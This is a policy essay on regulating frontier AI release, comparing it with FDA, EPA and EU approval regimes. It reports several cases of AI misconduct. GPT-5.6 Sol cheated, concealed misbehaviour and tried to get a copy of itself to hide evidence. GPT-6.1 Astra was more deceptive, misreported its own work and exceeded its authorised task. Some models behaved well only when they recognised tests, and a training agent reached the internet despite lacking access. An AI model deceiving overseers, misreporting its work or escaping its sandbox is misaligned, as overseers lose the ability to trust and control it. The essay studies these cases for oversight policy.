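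Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works, as well as observe its actions. In METR's tests and in incidents that OpenAI reported to it, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and once tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR took some comfort from this openness because OpenAI, having caught these problems, would probably also have caught worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

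GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, but its chain of thought is harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it would be for a model whose reasoning was easier to follow, although this difficulty does not show that the model hides anything.

### Inspecting a model's internals

If researchers can't rely on what a model does or writes, they can examine the calculations inside it. They look for a pattern of activity that accompanies an idea, such as "this is a test", then suppress or strengthen that pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes.

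In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations. Some of its good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test. But the researchers could not be sure that each pattern represented only what they thought, and suppressing it may have disturbed other abilities.

In another experiment that year, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

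This is a good argument for giving outside testers more access than a chat window provides. But the teams in the experiment knew there was something to find. An inspector who finds nothing in a new model cannot tell whether the model has no hidden aim or the method missed it. Nobody has yet shown how often such methods miss a problem that arose on its own in a large model, so a clean inspection can add only a little to the case for release.

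### Refusing a model on partial evidence

Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can yet list a general-purpose model's possible harms or estimate how likely they are. If so, no set of tests can prove that the model is safe. Some critics conclude that approval cannot work for such models.

A regulator needs much less evidence to refuse a model than to call it safe. Suppose a set of tests catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of harmless ones. If an expert initially thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, a failure raises this to 57 per cent, while a pass lowers it only to about 4.5 per cent. Whatever the expert's starting estimate, a failure multiplies the odds of danger by 12, and a pass reduces them by a little more than half. A failure can therefore justify refusal even though the tests cover only some of the dangers.

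In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, did not always accurately describe what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. According to Mint, it also sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

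The model improved on its predecessor in being less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off. A more persistent model finishes more work but is also more likely to push past a limit that should have stopped it.

OpenAI did not need a complete list of harms to make this decision. It compared the model with its predecessor and found that the newer model was worse in important ways. But the company had chosen the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result, and it could have decided differently. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name, so readers could not judge the quality of the tests or the size of the decline.

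OpenAI also gave up less by this decision than it might seem. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Altman said the model would not have been good for users and put the decision down to the normal course of business. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to pull the model. The case is weaker evidence of what a company would do about a model that customers loved but that might help a few of them build a weapon.

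OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Retraining after a failed test is the right response if it removes the fault, but it also gives a developer another chance to pass by luck. The imaginary tests above miss 40 per cent of dangerous models. If a developer submitted five equally dangerous versions in turn, and each had an independent 40 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. A regulator would therefore need to know about every failed version and keep some of its tests secret.

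### Safety cases for training

Developers can combine all these kinds of evidence in a safety case, as oil platform operators do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to justify developing and releasing a model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still describe the debate about safety cases for AI as nascent.

For example, a developer might claim that its new model will not give criminals much help in attacking computer networks. It could argue that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that within a day its staff close the account of anyone who gets past the filters, and that nobody can do much damage with the model in a day. The developer would support the first claim with adversarial tests, the second with records of past cases, and the third with capability evaluations. If a reviewer is 90 per cent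 sure of each claim, and the doubts are independent, she can be only 73 per cent sure that all three are true. The argument would also fail if better tools later allowed people to do much more damage with the model in a day.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

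The accompanying guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Under these guidelines, developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a task, and attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The programs that score a model should not have access to its chain of thought, because a model penalised for bad reasoning may learn to hide it.

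IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines would also let the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. Any safety case that relied on staff responding quickly would have to give a reason to expect a faster response next time.

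The guidelines are sensible, but most describe good practice, much like the process records that aviation regulators accept for software. A developer could follow them all and still not know how likely a disaster is. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks full compliance would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes, and he would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting those attempts would be an improvement, because companies could learn from the ones that nearly succeeded.

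OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, but no outside body has to approve them.

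### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company to examine some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

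Apollo's assignment resembles a safety-case review. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months on four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A single counterexample could disprove any of the last three. Finding none in four months would be much weaker evidence that they are true, especially if the models recognised the tests.

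The assessors have less access than Altman suggested in September, when he promised outsiders "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

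OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that refusal.

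These terms are better than the ones METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had not used its review to change METR's conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

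## Who must prove what, and what happens if the regulator does not act

Apollo's four-month study at OpenAI may well end without a clear answer, and somebody will still have to decide what to do with the models. If the evidence clearly shows that a product is dangerous or that it is safe, a sensible regulator will reach the same decision whoever had to supply the evidence. The burden of proof affects the outcome only when the evidence is insufficient, as it usually is for a new technology.

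### How much risk justifies a refusal

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to release a product that will do serious harm with probability q. Releasing it brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is harmful, and blocking it brings neither. On average, release is worth (1 − q)B − qL, which is more than zero only if

q < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be as large as the benefit, the regulator should accept any risk below 50 per cent. If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, it should release the product only if the risk is below 1 per cent.

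Now suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and experts who have studied a new AI model estimate its risk, q, at between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Neither the developer nor the regulator can show which side of the threshold the risk is on. The model therefore stays off the market if the developer must show that the risk is below 1 per cent, and goes on sale if the regulator must show that it is above. If the estimates ran from 10 to 30 per cent, the regulator could block the model whoever bore the burden of proof.

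A developer that decides for itself will tend to accept more risk than the public should. Suppose a model would bring either $10 billion in benefits or $990 billion in losses, which again gives a threshold of 1 per cent. The developer would keep $2 billion of the benefits and could lose at most the $18 billion it owns, so its own threshold is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10 per cent.

The rule also leaves out a third option, waiting to learn more. If L is 99 times B and q is 0.8 per cent, release is narrowly justified under the rule, with an average gain of 0.2B. Suppose a three-month test would reveal whether the model is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 5 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.94B, because the developer releases the model only if it is safe. Even if the test caught only half of the harmful models, waiting would be worth about 0.55B. A delay without testing reduces the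 benefit by the same amount but provides no information about whether the model is harmful.

Waiting has much less of an advantage over immediate release if the developer can undo the release. If the developer could switch the model off at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to 9B, immediate release would be worth 0.92B, almost as much as waiting. Developers can't do this once people have downloaded a model's weights, which is a further reason to be stricter with models whose weights anybody can download.

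Whoever applies the rule must choose the values of L and B. Someone who thinks a model could end civilisation can choose an L so large that no test would ever justify release, while someone who expects it to cure cancer can choose a very large B. Legislators therefore usually decide who must supply the evidence, how long the regulator has to examine it, and what happens if the regulator misses the deadline, rather than writing a value of q into law.

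### What silence has meant for drugs, devices and chemicals

The US drug law of 1938 required manufacturers to submit safety tests, but they could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the period. The FDA could extend it to at most 180 days.

Thalidomide nearly reached American pharmacies under this rule. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data insufficient, but she had no proof that the drug was dangerous. She kept declaring the application incomplete, and each new submission started a new 60-day period, until doctors in Germany linked the drug to birth defects in November 1961. A busier reviewer could have let one of those periods expire without acting, which would have allowed the company to sell the drug.

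In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a company must wait for approval even if the FDA misses its 180-day deadline for reviewing a new drug. This gives the agency less reason to hurry, and by the 1980s reviews often took more than two years. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted performance targets in return. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote with Ezell about approval regulation for AI, reported with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than others. Reviewers may have rushed, or the most doubtful drugs may have taken longest to review.

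Device law sets different defaults for sales and trials when the FDA does not act. The FDA is supposed to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days and on premarket approval within 180, but the company may not sell the device if the agency misses the deadline. A company that wants to run a trial may begin if the FDA has not responded after 30 days. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes fewer patients and needs an ethics committee's approval.

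The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was in a much weaker position under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to test the chemical, and it could start production if the EPA did nothing. Companies had little reason to test, since a bad result could only hurt them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 per cent of these notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests, but it generally first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests.

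Companies could also keep selling about 62,000 chemicals already in use. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. Two years later a court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Asbestos was already well known to cause cancer, so the agency lost because of the standard of proof, not a lack of evidence of harm.

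Since 2016 the EPA has had to reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The refund puts some pressure on the agency without exposing the public to an unreviewed chemical.

A law can place the burden of proof on a company and still let it go ahead if the regulator does not respond. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which took effect in 2007, has an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply data on its hazards. The European Chemicals Agency first checks only that the file is complete, and a company with a new substance may start production after three weeks if it hears nothing. The agency later examines the quality of the data in a selection of files, and has often found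 important information missing.

### The executive order and the bills in Congress

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, puts no burden on AI developers. Under the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

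The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if it is too short to find the risks. Another gap is that the order does not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon unless the model also has advanced cyber capabilities.

Developers have had less freedom in practice than on paper. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process with no published criteria, in which companies probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, and the government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 altogether. The White House has since said it will keep its review framework secret, so developers cannot know in advance what evidence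 will satisfy the government.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected on the day of the order that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial changes, and to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

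The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government did not finish the review in time. This resembles the 1938 drug law. Much would depend on whether an incomplete submission suspended the deadline, as it did for Kelsey. If it did not, a developer could gain by answering the NSA's questions slowly.

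Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that puts the burden of proof on the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises a Politico report on the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no other federal agency could suspend the model.

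This is narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. The standard in that framework was "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A small chance of an enormous disaster years from now could meet that standard without being imminent. Quartz (2026) lists four kinds of risk in the June framework, and the fourth, AI that speeds up the development of AI, is missing from the published accounts of the October draft. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals.

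A high standard protects developers from arbitrary decisions, and the draft would still require them to test their models, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluation. But the accounts do not specify how probable the harm would have to be. If a judge required proof that a disaster was more likely than not, a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing one would stay on sale.

The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary act without first getting a judge's agreement. The secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to the research model that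 broke into Hugging Face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than this bill.

Senators have discussed a third arrangement. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The company would have to sue under this plan, whereas the government would have to sue under Anthropic's draft. The difference matters most while the case is pending, because the model would normally be off the market under the Senate plan and on the market under Anthropic's.

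### The industry's two agencies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares frontier models with aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied the company's framework. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. A government agency or private bodies under government inspection could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release only because of one of these four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

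The comparison with aviation holds only partly. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, so insufficient evidence keeps the aircraft out of passenger service. Under the measures Amodei lists, the government can stop a model if it determines from the tests that the risks are unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, the model could apparently go on sale.

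Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a different plan in July. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that the securities industry funds and the US government oversees. AI companies would fund a similar body, but independent experts would make up most of its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The developer would then bear the burden of proof, which would make this plan the closest of these to premarket approval.

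The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more sceptical. He pointed out that international standards bodies in banking worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties, and warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems". Hassabis does not say what evidence would show that the voluntary stage had succeeded, or who would decide to end it.

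### Europe, the states and a comparison

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need approval, so it can release the model without waiting for the Commission to respond. The Commission can later demand information, test the model itself, and restrict or withdraw it.

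California's SB 53, from 2025, has lighter requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and notify the state of critical incidents. Some state laws also cover outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts. An audit can show that a company has broken its own rules, but it stops a release only if the law gives it that effect.

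The table compares these regimes with premarket approval for devices.

| Regime | Who must prove something | What they must show | Who decides on release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval for devices | Manufacturer | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | FDA | No sale |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Nothing, though developers may offer access | Developer | Release |
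| American AI Security Act | Developer supplies access and data | That it has followed the NSA's recommendations | NSA, within 30 or 60 days | Release |
| FRONTIER Act (power to suspend) | Government | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer, unless the commerce secretary intervenes | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a fixed level of harm | Developer, unless a judge intervenes | Release |
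| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Developer submits to tests, government finds danger | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Government | Apparently release |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Developer | A pass in the body's tests | Standards body | No release |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developer | That it has assessed and reduced the risks | Developer, unless the Commission intervenes | Release |
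| California's SB 53 | Developer | A published framework and a report on the model | Developer | Release |

Suppose a developer finishes a model that has, on the best available evidence, a 5 per cent chance of giving serious help to somebody planning a biological attack. A further test would establish whether it does, but would take 90 days. If the threshold for acceptable risk is a 1 per cent chance, the developer should wait for the test before releasing the model.

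Under the executive order, the developer could release the model at once. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could recommend waiting, but it would have to complete its review within 60 days and justify the recommendation without the missing result. Under Anthropic's draft, a 5 per cent suspicion would probably not persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. The commerce secretary would face the same difficulty under the FRONTIER Act, but would not need a judge's order. Hassabis's body could refuse a pass until it had the result, if its rules let it take more than 30 days. For a medical device, the FDA could tell the manufacturer that its evidence was insufficient.

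A few members of Congress would go further than any regime in the table. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. During the pause, developers could not proceed, whatever evidence they produced. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a less drastic bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown.

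None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus on which ideas could pass. Trump, who could veto a bill, has encouraged the industry to police itself. Sriram Krishnan, his senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

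### Delay

Reviews under the American AI Security Act would last at most 60 days, so the complaint that drug approval takes years does not apply to it. Even if a model is out of date after six months, as Al-Qareh argued, each model would still have six months on the market, because its successor would also have to wait 60 days. During the delay, users lose the difference between the new model and the one they already have. If the new model is 10 per cent more useful, a 60-day delay is as bad for them as going without the old model for six days.

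The delay does more harm when people could use the new model to protect themselves. A hospital cannot use a model to find flaws in its computer systems until it has access, and in the meantime criminals can attack those systems with another model. The executive order partly deals with this by giving trusted partners early access. De Mooy objects that roughly 100 organisations have such access and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them, so researchers and smaller firms may never get it.

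De Mooy thinks that a review should have a fixed maximum length and that the developer should be free to release the model when that time runs out. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name a legal power and give its reasons. This would protect well against officials who stall for political reasons, but less well against a danger that takes more than 30 days to find. The NSA might also run out of time because several developers had submitted models in the same week.

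A milder default could let a developer offer the model to a limited group of users once the deadline passed, which would preserve part of the benefit and reduce the harm from an undiscovered danger. The government could also have to refund a fee, as the EPA does. If the developer intends to publish the model's weights, a missed deadline should probably not permit release.

### Cost, large firms and foreign rivals

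Approval may also entrench the companies that can afford it. Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if their developers earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Such exemptions largely address the concern for small firms, but they are less helpful to a company that has just passed the thresholds and has to compete with much larger ones.

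The design of the penalties matters for such a company. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation, the Great American AI Act, included penalties of up to $1 million a day. Over a year, the maximum would be $365 million, which could ruin a developer with revenue of $500 million but would be less than 1 per cent of the revenue of one with $50 billion. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem by tying penalties to a company's global revenue.

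Suspicion is still reasonable when large companies write the rules for their own industry. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may still hesitate to report problems. Congress could reduce this pressure by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators and collect the fees from developers. But a company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad, and Anthropic's proposals would impose real costs on Anthropic.

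Foreign competition is a harder problem. If a Chinese developer releases an equally dangerous model anyway, L in the decision rule shrinks to the extra harm the American model would cause, so the regulator should tolerate a higher q. This argument is strong for dangers such as phishing, where criminals can use whichever model is available, but weaker for loss of control, because each additional system that might escape adds its own risk.

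A national regulator can apply the same rules to every model offered in its market, as drug regulators do. Hassabis wants the same rules for all frontier models, whatever their origin, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. Such a body could keep a foreign company from selling access to American businesses, but it could not stop Americans from downloading published weights or protect them from an attack launched abroad.

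Politicians also cite China to argue for particular kinds of regulation. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the Great American AI Act draft, warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China" (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). She was objecting to fifty different state laws and offered the federal bill as the remedy. Gottheimer said that reviews would let the country "win the race the right way" (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). Neither offered evidence of how much time a review would take compared with the American lead.

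The government could also use the power to block models for political ends. After the suspension of Fable 5, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government could use the same export-control powers against any company that became inconvenient. This risk is a good reason to require clear criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, all of which De Mooy recommends. It is a weaker reason to oppose an approval requirement, because the government suspended Fable 5 without any approval law. A new law would reduce the risk only if it also limited the existing export-control powers, as Anthropic's draft apparently would.

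### When approval protects the manufacturer from lawsuits

Approval can change who pays for an injury as well as who may sell a product. In 1996 a doctor was treating a blocked artery in Charles Riegel's heart when the balloon catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. The manufacturer, Medtronic, had premarket approval for the catheter. The label warned against use in arteries like Riegel's, and the doctor had inflated the balloon beyond the stated limit. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, claiming among other things that the design was defective.

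In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the manufacturer in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The 1976 device law forbids states to impose safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. The Court held that a jury's verdict can be such a requirement, because it would in effect require the manufacturer to make a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients whom the device has helped, whereas the FDA considers both. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to compensation.

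The protection depends on the kind of review. In an earlier case, also against Medtronic, the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that had entered the market through 510(k), largely because equivalence to an older device is not a finding of safety. Patients with ASR hips could therefore also sue, and in 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of their claims. Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements, for instance when making the device. Congress never passed a similar bar on lawsuits over prescription drugs, and in 2009 the Court let a patient sue over the label of a drug that the FDA had approved.

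AI legislation raises the same question because most of the federal proposals would override some state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. FedScoop reports that the draft would still have allowed state laws of "general applicability" and rules on models already in use. Negligence law, under which most injured people would sue, is a law of general applicability. But the Riegels argued that negligence law applies to everybody and is not aimed at devices, and the Court rejected that argument. A bill meant to preserve injury suits should therefore do so expressly.

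According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could keep stricter statutes, but the bill would not by itself settle whether a court should treat a jury's verdict as a stricter rule.

Other bills would make lawsuits easier. Crowell & Moring mention two that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators: the AI Agent Accountability Act, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House draft with a similar aim. Lawsuits also produce evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that it never gave the regulator. If approval ended such suits, the regulator would lose a way to discover that it had approved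 a model on incomplete information.

There is a case for giving developers some protection from lawsuits. A developer that has disclosed everything, passed demanding tests and followed the regulator's conditions could still face juries in fifty states, each with its own idea of a safe model. Protection would also give developers a reason to seek a thorough review. But it makes sense only if someone has weighed the risks and benefits, as the FDA had for Riegel's catheter. Under the American AI Security Act, a model could reach the market because the NSA ran out of time to review it. Congress should make clear that such a release gives the developer no defence in court.

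## Changes, incidents and withdrawal after release

Ordinary use of a product produces evidence that no trial could have supplied. A regulator that can count on receiving it may require less evidence before sale, so that patients do not wait years for an answer that use would soon provide.

The FDA's *Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015) covers when manufacturers of Class III devices may collect some of their data after approval. According to a 2021 notice in the Federal Register, they may do so if the remaining uncertainty is acceptable given the device's overall benefits and risks. FDAnews' *FDA to Balance Premarket, Postmarket Data Requests* reports that the agency is more willing to wait for data if the device addresses an unmet medical need, if the open questions concern uncommon or minor risks, or if the technology is already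 well understood.

The bargain harms patients whenever a device turns out to be bad. Suppose surgeons put a new implant into 1,000 patients a month, and it injures 5 more in every 100 than the older implant would have. If the regulator takes two years to notice and stop the sales, the implant will cause 1,000 × 24 × 0.05 = 1,200 extra injuries, compared with 300 if the regulator takes six months. Good surveillance therefore lets a regulator accept a product whose safety is less certain. But somebody has to notice the injuries, connect them with the implant, know how many patients have one, and be able to stop its use.

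### Reports, identifiers and registries

American manufacturers must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could contribute to one if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the agency and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, they contain the names of the device and its maker, the type of event, a short account of what happened and any comments from the manufacturer.

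Many events never reach the database. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of small screws that hold an artery graft in place, states that about 5 per cent of reports come from hospitals and clinics. A nurse may not realise that the device caused the problem, and reporting takes time and may lead to legal action. Until 2019, a separate FDA programme also kept many manufacturers' reports out of public view, according to the Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*.

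MAUDE also doesn't record how many people have each device, so its reports alone can't be turned into a rate. The researchers who studied the screws had to ask the manufacturer, which estimated that doctors had used about 7,000 systems. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* examined catheters that treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses, and found that strokes made up a high proportion of the 403 reports about one of them. The proportion does not show that this catheter causes more strokes than its rivals. Suppose two catheters each cause ten strokes in 10,000 procedures. If one maker also reports 990 minor faults and the other only 90, strokes make up 1 per cent of the first maker's reports and 10 per cent of the second's, although the risk of stroke is the same.

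A report is also of little use if nobody can tell which product it concerns. Since 2013 the FDA has been phasing in unique device identifiers, codes on the label that give the exact model and usually the batch or serial number. The codes help only if people record them. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* linked the identifier database to reports of harm by product code, which identifies a type of device rather than one company's version of it.

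A registry solves most of these problems. The Australian joint registry receives a form naming the implant for almost every hip replacement in the country, and another if a surgeon later has to replace it. Suppose 1,000 people get a new hip and about ten would normally need another operation in the first year. If 25 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Without a record of the other 975 patients, those 25 reports would have meant almost nothing.

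This is how Australia found the fault in the ASR hip, which American surgeons were using after regulators cleared it by comparison with earlier implants. In 2011 Richard de Steiger and colleagues reported registry data showing that 9.3 per cent of ASR XL hips had needed another operation within five years, compared with 3.4 per cent of other conventional hip replacements. The registry had flagged the ASR implants in its annual reports from 2007, but it had no power to stop sales, and DePuy kept selling them in Australia for about two more years and elsewhere for longer.

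### Ordered studies and recalls

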